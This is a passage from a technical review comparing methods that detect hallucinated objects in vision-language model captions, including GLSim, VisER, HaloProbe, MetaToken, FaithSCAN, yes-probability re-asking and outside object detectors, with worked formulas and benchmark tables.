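Adding VR raised the AUROC by a further 2.3 points on the smaller model and 3.8 on the larger one. The gain on the smaller model comes from a test with only 416 hallucinated mentions. The AUROC also peaked at 85.66% in the paper's experiment with different weights, which would reduce that gain to 1.8 points.

VisER checks only whether an object exists, not its colour, number or position, and it needs access to the model's hidden vectors. According to the paper, names with several tokens may also cause trouble, and its results support this. Scoring the last token of a name instead of the first lowered VisER's AUROC from 86.17% to 79.64% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas the same change had barely affected GLSim.

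VisER needed 13.33 GB of memory on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same as reading the word probabilities and slightly less than GLSim's 13.54 GB. It checked the objects in 2.36 seconds, compared with 3.19 seconds for asking the model a yes-or-no question about each one. These times can't be compared with the milliseconds reported for Instruction Lens Score, because the two groups used different hardware and may have timed different parts of the work.

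### Which source is misleading?

The two methods run their main check in opposite directions. Lai and colleagues treat the patches as misleading and correct them with the prompt tokens, whereas *VisER* treats the scene information in the last prompt token as misleading and corrects it with the patches. *VisER* also makes a separate comparison with the prefix.

| | Instruction Lens Score | VisER |
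|---|---|---|
| Possible misleading source | Image tokens | Last prompt token, prefix |
| Evidence used as the check | Object word's probability at the prompt tokens | Object word's probability at the image tokens, image share of support |
| Strongest effect of the multiplier | Reduces the score to almost zero | Halves the compatibility |
| Final step | Weighted sum | Weighted sum |

So their weak points differ. Instruction Lens Score should catch the handbag on the motorcycle if the prompt tokens give "handbag" little probability. At the party, though, the prompt tokens might give "table" a high probability, and the multiplier would barely lower the table's score. VisER's gate should catch the table if the patches around the cake don't decode to "table". The leather seat may open the gate for the handbag, but VE stays low because a handbag has little to do with the scene.

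Both directions improved detection on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so neither the patches nor the prompt tokens can be the only misleading source. Each probably contains information that the other lacks, but a plain sum could use that information too. The researchers' explanations of why the check works are based mainly on selected pictures and average scores. They did not count how many of the hallucinations with misleading patches or misleading scenes each check corrected.

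The last step also brings back part of the original objection, particularly for VisER. Suppose the ski has a VE of 0.10 and a VR of 0.65, and a real object has 0.30 and 0.50. With α = 0.4, the ski scores 0.43 and the real object 0.42, because high image support outweighs the lack of evidence for an actual ski. The paper proves that a real object scores higher than a hallucinated one if it is at least as good on both parts and better on one. Any weighted sum with positive weights has this property, which doesn't guarantee the correct ranking when the two parts disagree.

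A fair test of multiplication would compare the product of two scores with a weighted sum of the same scores, after tuning the weight. Neither group reports such a test. Lai and colleagues chose multiplication because it let them combine their confidence score with others that have very different ranges, such as SVAR and Internal Confidence, without finding a new scaling factor for each.

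## The view that labelled examples should set the combination

A fixed sum or product applies the same preset weight or multiplier to every mention. But the most reliable signal differs between models, and when Chen and colleagues searched for GLSim's best weight on COCO, they got values from 0.3 to 0.8. It probably differs between words too, since weak patch evidence suggests hallucination more strongly for a bus than for a distant cup. Position also matters, because hallucinations are rarer at the start of a caption than near the end. Supporters of trained detectors argue that a classifier can learn how to account for all these differences from mentions labelled as real or hallucinated, whereas nobody can do so by hand.

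### Logistic regression and stacking

Logistic regression turns several scores, s₁ to s_n, into a probability:

p(real) = σ(b + a₁s₁ + … + a_n s_n), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts b and the weights a₁ to a_n to make the probabilities fit the labelled mentions as well as possible. An uninformative score tends to get a weight near zero.

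Suppose training gives the global and local scores a weight of 10 each and sets b to −6.5. The hallucinated dining table from the party, with invented scores of 0.45 and 0.10, gets σ(−1) = 0.27. A real person there, with invented scores of 0.40 and 0.35, gets σ(1) = 0.73. Since σ always rises with its input, the ranking is the same as for a fixed sum with w = 0.5. With only two scores, logistic regression differs from GLSim's formula only in that the weight is learned from labels and the result is a probability.

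A weight that changes from mention to mention requires a more flexible classifier. Gradient boosting, the approach behind XGBoost, adds decision trees one at a time, and each tree corrects errors made by the earlier ones. A tree can apply one rule to early words and another to late ones.

In stacking, several detectors each turn one kind of evidence into a probability, and a second classifier, often a logistic regression, combines these probabilities. The second classifier should learn from examples that the detectors did not train on. Otherwise, a detector that has memorised its training examples will look more reliable than it is.

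An early example for VLMs comes from Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024), in *MetaToken*. They describe each object mention with 42 numbers: its position, how often the caption names the object, the attention of 32 heads to the image, and eight measures based on word probabilities. They captioned 5,000 images from COCO and 5,000 street scenes from BDD100K, and trained on 80% of the captions. The AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

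| Detector | COCO | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability, logistic regression | 70.53% | 61.25% |
| Entropy, logistic regression | 62.73% | 56.57% |
| All 42 numbers, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.46% |
| All 42 numbers, gradient boosting | 91.01% | 89.56% |

Most of the improvement came from using more signals. Gradient boosting, which can vary its rules between mentions, added at most 2.3 points across four VLMs and both datasets. This only weakly supports the idea that weights need to change from word to word.

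Training does better in the comparison with a hand-made rule. Zhou and colleagues flagged words by setting thresholds on each word's probability and position. On InstructBLIP's captions, this rule caught 76.5% of hallucinations but also flagged 42.2% of real objects. MetaToken caught 80% and flagged only 15.9% of real objects, though it also used more signals. Its probabilities were also accurate, differing from observed rates by an average of 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points.

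The number of times the caption names the object ranked first among the inputs, attention ranked second, and relative position ranked last. Position may matter more than this suggests, because the third-ranked input is a running total of log probabilities from the start of the caption, which falls with every word and so already carries information about position. A practical drawback of the top-ranked input is that an object's mentions can't be counted until the caption is complete.

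### Separating caption clues from internal signals

Zohrabi and colleagues worry that a classifier will rely on position and repetition because these are easy to learn, and neglect the more complicated signals inside the vision-language model. They still want to use position, because the attention gap between real and hallucinated words often vanished or reversed when they held position fixed. Their detector, HaloProbe, therefore uses two models.

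The external features, x_e, are the word's position in the caption, how often the caption mentions the object, and whether this is the first mention. The internal features, x_i, come mostly from attention. For every head in every layer, HaloProbe takes the 20 patches with the most attention and computes the average and the entropy of their weights. It does this at the object word and at the next step, which gives 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The remaining internal features are three measures of confidence from the output layer. The attention features measure how strongly and how narrowly a word attends to the image, but not whether the patches match the word.

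The calculation has three steps.

1. Train a classifier f on both sets of features, using balanced data. If 90% of mentions at some position are real, repeat the hallucinated examples until the two classes are equal there, and do the same for repetition. The external features then no longer predict the label by themselves, so f has to learn from the internal ones. With equal classes, Bayes' rule gives

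   f = p(x_i | real, x_e) / [p(x_i | real, x_e) + p(x_i | hallucinated, x_e)]

   Dividing f by 1 − f cancels the denominator and leaves the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the internal signals fit a real object than a hallucinated one:

   f / (1 − f) = p(x_i | real, x_e) / p(x_i | hallucinated, x_e)

2. Train a second model, g, on the original, unbalanced data. It estimates the probability that the object is real from its position and repetition count alone.

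3. Multiply the likelihood ratio by the odds from g, as Bayes' rule requires:

   p / (1 − p) = [f / (1 − f)] × [g / (1 − g)]

   Solving for p gives the final probability that the object is real:

   p = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

Suppose the internal signals moderately suggest that the object is real, with f = 0.7, and the word comes early in the caption, where g = 0.9. Then p = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 0.95. If g is 0.5, p = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7, so p equals f when the prior is neutral. If the word comes so late that g is 0.3, the two sources cancel out and p is 0.5.

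This has the form of the full product rule, but HaloProbe does not require the signals to be independent within each class, because f estimates what the internal signals add once the external features are known. HaloProbe has no weight to tune, and any error comes from the estimates of f and g.

### Detection, and choosing between captions

Zohrabi and colleagues trained and tested HaloProbe on 5,000 COCO images, split evenly, with labels from CHAIR's matching method. It reached an AUROC of 93.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.8% on Shikra and 93.6% on MiniGPT-4. Its accuracy on LLaVA was 90.0%, compared with about 84.6% for calling every mention real.

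The paper's comparison with other detectors is less reliable because it copies their results from earlier publications that used different images. The figures for Internal Confidence, for instance, come from 200 images that other researchers chose for provoking hallucinations. HaloProbe also scores repeated mentions of an object, which are mostly real, whereas Park and Li score only the first mention, as do Chen and colleagues. HaloProbe's 93.5% is therefore not directly comparable with the 83.5% that GLSim reached in Chen and colleagues' test.

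The tests of HaloProbe's own parts are more informative. On LLaVA, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| External features only | 81.7% |
| Internal features only | 92.1% |
| Both, in one classifier trained on unbalanced data | 92.2% |
| Both, in HaloProbe | 93.5% |

Giving one classifier both kinds of features worked almost no better than using the internal signals alone. Separating the two kinds of features gained 1.3 points. Most of HaloProbe's accuracy comes from keeping thousands of attention values separate instead of adding them up, an approach Jiang, Chen and colleagues had already found to work well.

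HaloProbe can also guide the model towards better captions. The VLM writes five possible continuations of up to 20 tokens each, and HaloProbe scores them:

S = n_hal + c_hal − 0.1 × (n_real + c_real)

Here n_hal and n_real count the mentions it classifies as hallucinated and real. c_hal and c_real sum its confidence in those classifications and serve mainly to break ties. The program keeps the continuation with the lowest S, then repeats. The small reward for real objects discourages captions that avoid errors by naming very few objects.

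This cut the share of LLaVA captions with a hallucinated object to 25.2%, from 52.0% with ordinary beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations. The F1 for naming the right objects rose from 74.6% to 76.1%, so the captions did not improve just by leaving objects out. On the newer Qwen3-VL, the share fell from 25.8% to 15.6%. However, the detector was trained on the same type of labels used to score the captions, so some of the gain may come from avoiding words that CHAIR tends to mislabel.

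For this task, a single classifier trained on unbalanced data did nearly as well, at 25.5%. The two-model design mattered more when GPT-5 edited finished captions to remove the objects the detector had flagged. After editing, 17.6% of captions still contained a hallucination, compared with 28.8% for the single classifier. Well-adjusted probabilities probably matter more for editing than for choosing between captions because editing depends on a yes-or-no decision about each object.

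### Combining detectors of internal states

Two detectors for visual question answering provide larger-scale tests of learned combinations. Both evaluate whole answers rather than individual object mentions, so their results are only indirect evidence about hallucinated objects in captions.

In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) use stacking. For every attention head and every layer, they average the internal vectors over the words of an answer and train a separate logistic regression on the result. A model with 40 layers of 32 heads has 1,280 attention detectors and 40 hidden-state detectors. They rank the detectors on half of the validation data and keep the best 30 attention detectors and the best 10 hidden-state detectors. They then use the other half to add detectors one at a time, up to ten, as long as the AUROC improves. A final logistic regression combines the outputs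 of the selected detectors.

They tested three VLMs on two benchmarks. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with a reference, so an answer could count as hallucinated because the model lacked a fact. The AUROCs were:

| Benchmark and model | Attention | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama-3.2-11B | 84.3% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.1% | 86.4% | 87.4% |
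| CRAG-MM, Pixtral-12B | 80.0% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-11B | 85.7% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.0% | 76.2% | 74.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral-12B | 80.2% | 82.6% | 80.2% |

Using both kinds of signal beat the better one alone in only two of six cases, by 0.3 and 0.1 points, and did worse in the other four. One possible reason is the small amount of data for choosing detectors. Half of MMMU-Pro's validation set is fewer than 90 answers, so a detector can be chosen because it scored well by luck.

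The learned weights in the last step made little difference either. Replacing them with a simple average of the selected detectors changed the results in the last column by at most half a point. But combining many attention detectors improved on the best single one by 2.9 to 6.5 points in five of six cases. Labels therefore seem more useful for training and selecting detectors than for weighting them.

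Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSCAN*, instead let the weights change with each answer. Their network takes the probabilities, entropies and hidden vectors of the answer's tokens, along with patch vectors from the image encoder. It compresses each kind of signal k into a vector h_k of 64 numbers and computes a relevance score u_k from it. The combined vector is

h = Σ_k α_k h_k, where α_k = exp(u_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

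The weights α_k add up to 1, and the network can give more weight to the patches for one answer and to the text for another. A final layer turns the combined vector into a probability of hallucination.

Tong and colleagues trained the FaithSCAN network on 2,000 answers from each of three datasets and compared it with logistic regression on averages of the same kinds of signal. FaithSCAN had the higher AUROC in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On HalLoc-VQA with LLaVA-8B, for example, it scored 77.9%, against 73.3% for logistic regression. It came first in three of the nine combinations when compared with all the other detectors, including slower ones that query the model further or sample several answers.

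The tests also support the claim that no signal is best everywhere. Image signals clearly helped on POPE's questions about object presence, but their benefit was small or inconsistent on HalLoc-VQA and VQA v2, where many questions require more reasoning. When Chen and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to existing detectors' scores, the benefit of each kind of score also varied between VLMs.

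### The cost of labels

A trained detector needs new labels for each VLM, since models differ in their layers, heads and typical mistakes. HaloProbe was trained on captions of 2,500 images and MetaToken on captions of 4,000, while Chen and colleagues used 500 images to set GLSim's layers, patches and weight.

Proponents can reply that these labels take little effort to produce, since CHAIR's matching is automatic. Training MetaToken's logistic regression then took about half a second. For questions without a fixed list of objects, Tong and colleagues had a larger VLM judge each answer against a reference. On 100 answers from each of four datasets, its labels agreed with human ones 95% to 99% of the time. But both ways of labelling need images that somebody has already annotated, which may not exist for a new use such as medical scans.

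Another problem with labels based only on an object's presence or absence is that they don't teach a classifier the difference between naming an object and claiming that it is there. For example, a caption that mentions "a bench for people to sit on" does not claim that the image shows any people. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected such mentions, along with negations, guesses and objects that appear only in pictures or logos. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of real objects. On average, trained detectors then flagged 56% of these harmless mentions as hallucinations, compared with 31% for detectors without training.

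This matters more for newer VLMs, which hedge more and hallucinate less. Of 1,000 mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 63 are hallucinated and 50 make no claim. At the rates in the benchmark, a classifier trained on the VLM's middle layer would flag about 43 of the hallucinations, 30 of the mentions that make no claim, and 89 real objects.

More examples can reduce false alarms on harmless mentions. For LLaVA-1.5, with about 100 harmless mentions in the training data, five trained detectors flagged 4–6% of such mentions, down from 18–52%. Four newer models needed five to ten times as much of this data, relative to the number of hallucinations in training, to reach 5–10%. The detectors then missed more real errors. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share that one attention-based detector caught fell from 64% to 51%.

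### When the captions change

A classifier can learn a shortcut, such as "late words are hallucinated", that works only while captions keep the same pattern. But classifiers trained on hidden vectors seem to use more than word position. They still had AUROCs of 76% to 89% when Hsu and colleagues compared real and hallucinated mentions at matching positions.

Wording is another possible shortcut. The same researchers trained a classifier on a text-only language model. On the four newer VLMs, it caught 50% to 68% of hallucinations at the same threshold, compared with 63% to 75% for the classifier that used the VLM's middle layer. Much of what a trained detector learns could therefore be how a VLM phrases its mistakes. Those clues are useful, but they may disappear when a different prompt changes the wording.

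HaloProbe's balanced training is meant to prevent shortcuts. To test it, Zohrabi and colleagues selected hallucinated words from positions 10 to 30 and real ones from positions 110 to 130, the opposite of the usual pattern. An ordinary classifier was 52.7% accurate, barely better than guessing. HaloProbe was 62.3% accurate, which is better but still poor.

The formula suggests why. Suppose an early word is hallucinated and the internal signals correctly give it a low score, f = 0.3, but the prior g is 0.95 because early words are usually real. Then p = 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035) = 0.89, and HaloProbe accepts the hallucination. The prior helps only while new captions resemble those it was trained on. A user who expects a different pattern could set g to 0.5 or retrain it without changing f, which a single classifier does not allow. Zohrabi and colleagues do not report testing either change.

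Changes in the data can reduce performance even more. When Tong and colleagues trained FaithSCAN on HalLoc-VQA and tested it on HaloQuest, whose questions often assume something false about the image, its AUROC was 50.8%, 39.3% and 41.2% on the three VLMs. The last two figures are worse than guessing, which means the detector tended to rate faithful answers as more likely to be hallucinated than answers that actually were. Tong and colleagues addressed this by training on several datasets at once, which raised the three figures to 69.7%, 79.6% and 74.9%. But on each of the three datasets, and with every VLM, the jointly trained detector scored 1.1 to 8.0 points lower than one trained on that dataset alone.

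## The view that the check should come from a second question or a second model

A trained detector gets its evidence from the model that made the mistake. If learned associations between cakes and tables led a VLM to write "table", they may also have shaped the hidden states that the detector reads. Ren and colleagues give a similar reason for using a separate visual model. The detector also needs access to hidden states, which most commercial VLMs don't give users, as Song, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*.

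Asking the same model a second question doesn't require access to its hidden vectors. The question can also leave out the caption, which removes the influence of the prefix, but the image encoder and learned associations stay the same. Using a second model can change those too, if it differs enough from the first.

### Asking about each object

The simplest check takes the object names from a finished caption and puts each one back to the model: "Is there a dining table in the image?" If the answer is "yes", the mention counts as real. Two groups compared this with their own detectors on COCO images and reported these accuracies:

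| Test | Model | Re-asking | Internal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Li | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.5% | 81.8% (GLSim) |
| Park and Li | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 80.9% | 83.6% (GLSim) |
| *VisER*, balanced classes | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.77% | 78.67% (VisER) |

Re-asking needs a separate question for every object, so on the smaller model it took 8.1 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 for GLSim. Neither accuracy in the first row is impressive, since calling every mention real would score about 78%. The published precision and recall imply that re-asking caught about 25% of the hallucinations and GLSim about 31%. GLSim had the advantage of a threshold tuned on labels.

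The balanced test used all 2,495 hallucinated mentions from 3,000 images and an equal number of real ones, so guessing would score 50%. The published figures imply that re-asking caught 39% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 3% of real objects, while VisER caught 82% and wrongly flagged 25%. A balanced test favours VisER's error rates, but if 78% of mentions were real, the same rates would give re-asking an accuracy of 84% and VisER 77%. VisER could use a different threshold for that mix, so a fair comparison has to be based on how well each method ranks mentions.

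### The probability of "yes"

Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, obtain a ranking by reading the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself. They use the logits ℓ at the end of the question and add up the different spellings of each answer:

P(yes) = Σ_yes e^ℓ / (Σ_yes e^ℓ + Σ_no e^ℓ)

On COCO, this probability had an AUROC of 92.6% with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 95.6% with Qwen3-VL-8B. In Chen and colleagues' test, GLSim reached 83.5% with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two tests used different images and captions, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the yes-or-no comparisons underestimated how well re-asking works.

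VLMs lean towards "yes", so the cut-off on the probability of "yes" has to be high. Rejecting the least certain 35% of mentions takes a cut-off of 0.75 on LLaVA and 0.9999 on Qwen3-VL. Using only the plain yes-or-no answer amounts to a cut-off near 0.5 on both models and loses most of the ranking. Wang and Lai avoid choosing a probability by keeping a record of earlier mentions and rejecting a fixed share from the bottom of the ranking. This needs no labels, but the user has to choose the share.

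Re-asking doesn't catch every error, because the models still said yes to 38% to 56% of their own hallucinated objects when asked about them separately. Wang and Lai therefore add a linear classifier that takes a middle-layer hidden vector at the object word as input. They train it without human labels, using four internal signals, including how little the vector changes when a grey image replaces the picture. They use the mentions that score worst on these signals as hallucinated examples and those that score best as real ones.

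The classifier placed 68% to 82% of the affirmed hallucinations among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the affirmed real objects. This counts against the strongest version of the shared-fault argument, because hidden vectors can contain evidence of an error that the model repeats when asked. The two scores combine by rank:

risk = 0.7 × rank(1 − P(yes)) + 0.3 × rank(classifier score)

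Across the two models and two datasets, COCO and AMBER, the combination beat re-asking alone by 0.8 to 2.3 AUROC points. The gain is small partly because re-asking is already very accurate. Using raw probabilities instead of ranks lowered the combined AUROC by up to 2.6 points.

Re-asking can also take much less computation than in Park and Li's test. Wang and Lai ask about an object as soon as LLaVA names it, reuse the computation already done for the image, and read one probability instead of generating an answer. If the system rejects the object, it goes back and makes the model write something else. With a target of rejecting 20% of mentions, re-asking alone reduced the hallucinated objects in 500 captions from 431 to 210, but it also removed 76 real objects and increased running time by 14%. Adding the classifier reduced the hallucinated objects to 183 and the lost real objects to 50,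 with running time 18% above the original.

### A larger model as judge

Park and Li also had LLaVA-1.5-13B judge captions written by LLaVA-1.5-7B. The judge received the image, the instruction and the caption. Its accuracy was 78.6% and it took 9.3 seconds per image, compared with 81.8% and 1.6 seconds for GLSim. The published precision and recall imply that it caught about 12% of the hallucinations, so it did no better than calling almost every object real.

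This is weak evidence against outside judges in general. The judge came from the same model family as the model it judged, so both may well make the same mistakes. The judge was also given the caption, which can mislead a judge the same way it misled the captioning model. Wang and Lai found that adding the caption to their question lowered the AUROC by 0.6 to 2.7 points.

### Outside scores for the scene and the region

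Outside models can supply both a global and a local score. An image-text matching model such as CLIP turns a picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a dining table" into vectors, and their cosine similarity measures how well the phrase fits the whole picture. An open-vocabulary object detector accepts any phrase and returns scored boxes around possible matches, and the highest box score serves as the local score.

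Woodpecker, a 2023 correction system, was an early example of checking a VLM's text against outside visual evidence. UniHD followed in 2024, and the version that Song, Qin and colleagues tested relies entirely on models accessed over the internet. More recent systems depend heavily on object detectors.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, look for each object with two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World. They treat an object as real if both detectors find it, treat it as hallucinated if neither does, and discard it if the two disagree. That works for building VLM training data, but a hallucination detector checking a live caption has to classify those discarded objects too.

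Ren and colleagues get both of their scores from a single detector, OWL-ViT. They search for each object with four phrases, such as "dining table" and "a photo of dining table". The semantic score is the average score of the best box for each phrase. The spatial score multiplies three numbers:

S_spatial = ρ × u × d

Here ρ is the share of phrases whose best boxes form one overlapping group, and u is the average intersection over union (IoU) within that group, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The value d is high when the best box scores clearly higher than the second-best.

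They compared their geometric mean, √(S_semantic × S_spatial), with other combinations on 1,531 object mentions from LLaVA's captions:

| Combination | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81.23% |
| Geometric mean | 84.61% |
| Harmonic mean | 84.63% |
| Lower of the two scores | 84.62% |

This comparison tests adding against multiplying more fairly than anything reported for Instruction Lens Score or VisER. It supports the idea that a strong score shouldn't make up for a weak one. But the arithmetic mean weighted both scores equally regardless of how much each varied, so a tuned weight might narrow the 3.4-point gap.

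The combination was only slightly better than either score alone when Ren and colleagues used it to delete objects from captions. It reduced the hallucinated share of LLaVA's object mentions from 13.8% to 8.2%, compared with 8.8% for either score alone. Deleting the same number of objects at random reduced the share to 12.5%, so shorter captions explain only a small part of the improvement. The filter deleted 464 objects although only 373 were clearly hallucinated, so it also removed real ones. Checking and editing added 16% to the running time.

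The spatial score is unreliable for repeated objects. Suppose a picture shows six cups and the method matches each of the four phrases to a different one. Then ρ is 0.25, and the method sets u to 0.25 because no boxes overlap. If d is 0.5, the spatial score is 0.03. A single cup matched to all four phrases, with u = 0.9 and d = 0.7, scores 0.63. Ren and colleagues name repeated, small and partly hidden objects as weaknesses of their method.

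### Presence and location in SAM 3

SAM 3, a model from Meta, takes a short noun phrase and outlines every matching object in a picture. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, split the task because recognising an object benefits from the whole scene while locating it is a local job. A learned vector called the presence token estimates the probability that the object is anywhere in the image. Other vectors, called object queries, each propose a region and estimate whether it matches, assuming that the object is present. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026), which tests SAM 3 on remote-sensing images, explains that the queries can then concentrate on separating objects from background. SAM 3 multiplies the two probabilities:

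score(i) = p(object is present) × p(region i matches | object is present)

This product follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it does not require the two signals to be independent. It also makes the local score conditional on the object being present. Suppose the region around the birthday cake is the best candidate for a table, with a conditional probability of 0.80, but the presence score is 0.05. The final score is then 0.04. The 0.80 only means that this region would be a good match if there were a table. Adding the two numbers, as GLSim adds its scores, would wrongly count the 0.80 as evidence that a table is present. For a hallucination detector, the presence score measures more directly whether the object is in the image.

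Carion and colleagues measured recognition with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions and about 0 for guessing. Adding the presence token raised it from 0.77 to 0.82, while the F1 for locating objects fell from 65.4 to 63.4. Training on phrases for plausible but absent objects, such as a dining table at a party, had a larger effect. In a separate experiment, using 30 such phrases per image raised the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.68.

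In another comparison, SAM 3 still fell short of people, with a coefficient of 0.82 against their 0.94. Replacing its presence score with that of a specially trained version of Llama 3.2, a Meta VLM, raised the coefficient to 0.86. A judge trained to decide what is in a picture can evidently be useful, even though Park and Li's untrained judge did poorly. However, these figures cover noun phrases in general, and accuracy may be lower on the absent objects that VLMs tend to name.

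### A test on medical scans

Song, Qin and colleagues use an outside model to check reports on CT and MRI scans. GPT-4.1-mini extracts the findings and body parts from a report, and a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, draws a box around each one. They trained this second model on 33,266 pairs of phrases and boxes. It also looks for a counterfactual, an alternative that should not be in the same place, such as the left kidney when the report mentions the right one. The uncertainty is:

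U = 1 − (s⁺ − IoU × s⁻)

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the model's confidence in the original and counterfactual boxes, and IoU is the overlap between the two boxes. A high U suggests a hallucination. For a hallucinated "normal right kidney", s⁺ was 0.536. The counterfactual, "thoracic cavity", had a confidence of 0.954 and a box that partly overlapped the first, which raised U to 0.815. Without the counterfactual, U would have been 0.46, below the suggested threshold of about 0.6.

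The test used 1,904 pairs of images and reports from MedGemma-27B, GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Grok-4-Fast, about half of them hallucinated. On MRI, the method caught 92% to 97% of the hallucinations, depending on the model that wrote the report, and 90% to 94% of its flags were correct. On CT, it caught only 60% to 63%, with a precision of 60% to 68%. UniHD caught 79% to 94% on CT, but its precision was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In the paper's own results, FaithScore, an earlier detector, was more precise than the method on the CT reports from Gemini and Grok, contrary to the paper's claim that the method had the highest precision on every type of scan.

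The counterfactual's value depended on how the researchers measured confidence. When they used the agreement between several sampled boxes, removing the counterfactual cut the AUROC from 88.1% to 35.7%, which is worse than random guessing. When they used token probabilities, the AUROC fell only from 87.6% to 84.0%.

The results may also overstate how well the method would work on spontaneous errors, because the researchers induced the hallucinations with mutually exclusive labels and the detector looks for the same kind of substitution. The test also cannot show whether a judge shares the faults of the model that wrote the report. GPT-5.1, prompted as a judge, caught 80% of the hallucinations in its own MRI reports and 66% to 77% in the other models' reports, but the errors in its own reports were induced too.

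### Shared encoders and missing categories

A detector that runs separately from the VLM may still share its errors. Carion and colleagues note that recent open-vocabulary detectors build on encoders such as CLIP, which LLaVA-1.5 also uses. If CLIP represents a leather motorcycle seat much like a handbag, the VLM and the detector may both mistake the seat for a handbag. Ren and colleagues suggest using several detectors to reduce the effect of any one detector's bias, though this would help less if the detectors shared an encoder or training data.

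Outside detectors are also much more accurate on some subjects than others. SAM 3's average precision for drawing boxes was 56.4 on COCO but 15.2 on RF100-VL, a collection that includes specialised subjects. Training on a few examples raised the RF100-VL score to 36.5. In an unfamiliar field, a detector's failure to find an object is weak evidence that the object is absent, and a system that treats it as proof will delete correct details.

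Checking only objects on a fixed list can increase hallucinations of objects outside it. When Wang and Lai checked Qwen3-VL's captions of 500 AMBER images against the benchmark's vocabulary, the model replaced some rejected objects with unlisted ones, and hallucinations of unlisted objects rose from 153 to 210. A much larger vocabulary cut total hallucinations from 312 to 9, but the captions also lost 24% of the real objects.

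## Whether the scores respond to the image or to the order of words

A detector can rank object mentions well without using the image. Chen and colleagues showed this with a token-position baseline, which rates an object as more likely to be hallucinated the later its name first appears in the caption. The baseline would give "dining table" and "giraffe" the same score at the same place in a caption, whatever the image showed.

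With LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 COCO images, the baseline did about as well as the best detectors. Hallucinated mentions are the positive class in the AUPR figures below, so random guessing would score 25.1%.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Token position | 83.4% | 54.7% |
| Token position ÷ caption length | 84.7% | 59.8% |
| GLSim | 83.5% | 60.7% |
| PAS | 84.0% | 56.5% |
| SVAR | 81.1% | 51.9% |
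| Contextual Lens | 79.3% | 55.5% |
| Internal Confidence | 78.6% | 57.5% |

No detector in the table has a higher AUROC than position divided by caption length. GLSim has a higher AUPR, by 6.0 points over plain position and 0.9 over the divided version, so the mentions it ranks as most suspicious are probably hallucinated more often than those ranked highest by position. Dividing by length also means that a program can't score anything until the caption is complete.

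### Why hallucinations come late

*Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that hallucination increased as the response length limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens, and that the errors tended to come in the later part of the long responses. The same year, Zhou and colleagues treated position in the response as one of three factors in object hallucination, alongside co-occurrence and uncertainty.

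Accumulating errors may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues add that VLMs may name large, obvious objects first and leave the small ones, which are harder to recognise, until later.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that length itself does not cause the hallucinations. In one experiment, they cropped COCO photographs to a central square with about a third of the original area and relabelled the objects. In another, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. Hallucinations came earlier in the response in both experiments, and adding more sentences to the prompt moved them earlier still.

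Their explanation is that the model runs out of objects it can recognise but keeps writing, and guesses at more, because a description has to seem complete. If so, position is a rough measure of how much of the recognisable content the model has already described. The fortieth word would be more likely to name a hallucinated object in a description of an empty beach than in one of a crowded street. However, Zheng and colleagues measured position as a share of the response's length, so changes in length may account for some of the shift.

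The image still influences what a model guesses, though position in the text may predict when it starts guessing. When the same researchers used five different prompts to get descriptions of each image, objects that appeared in only one of the five responses made up about 30% of the hallucinations.

### Moving a word without changing it

A score can fall along with position without depending on it. Since hallucinations come late, any accurate detector will give late words worse scores on average, and on LLaVA-1.5-13B four of the five white-box scores correlated strongly with position. To find out whether the scores depend on it, Chen and colleagues moved words within the caption. They took objects from the fifth sentence or later and made two edits:

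1. They removed all the complete sentences before the object and recomputed its score. The word now comes near the start, but the text that might have suggested it has also gone.
2. They replaced those sentences with filler of about the same length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." The word stays roughly where it was, but most of the information before it has gone.

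If a score depends only on position, the first edit changes it and the second does not. If it depends only on what the earlier sentences said, both edits change it by the same amount. Suppose removing the sentences lowers a word's hallucination score by 1.0 and replacing them lowers it by 0.33. Position then accounts for the other 0.67, or 67% of the change. The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B were:

| Detector | Share of the change due to position |
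|---|---|
| Contextual Lens | about 20% |
| GLSim | about 67% |
| SVAR | about 93% |
| PAS | about 98% |

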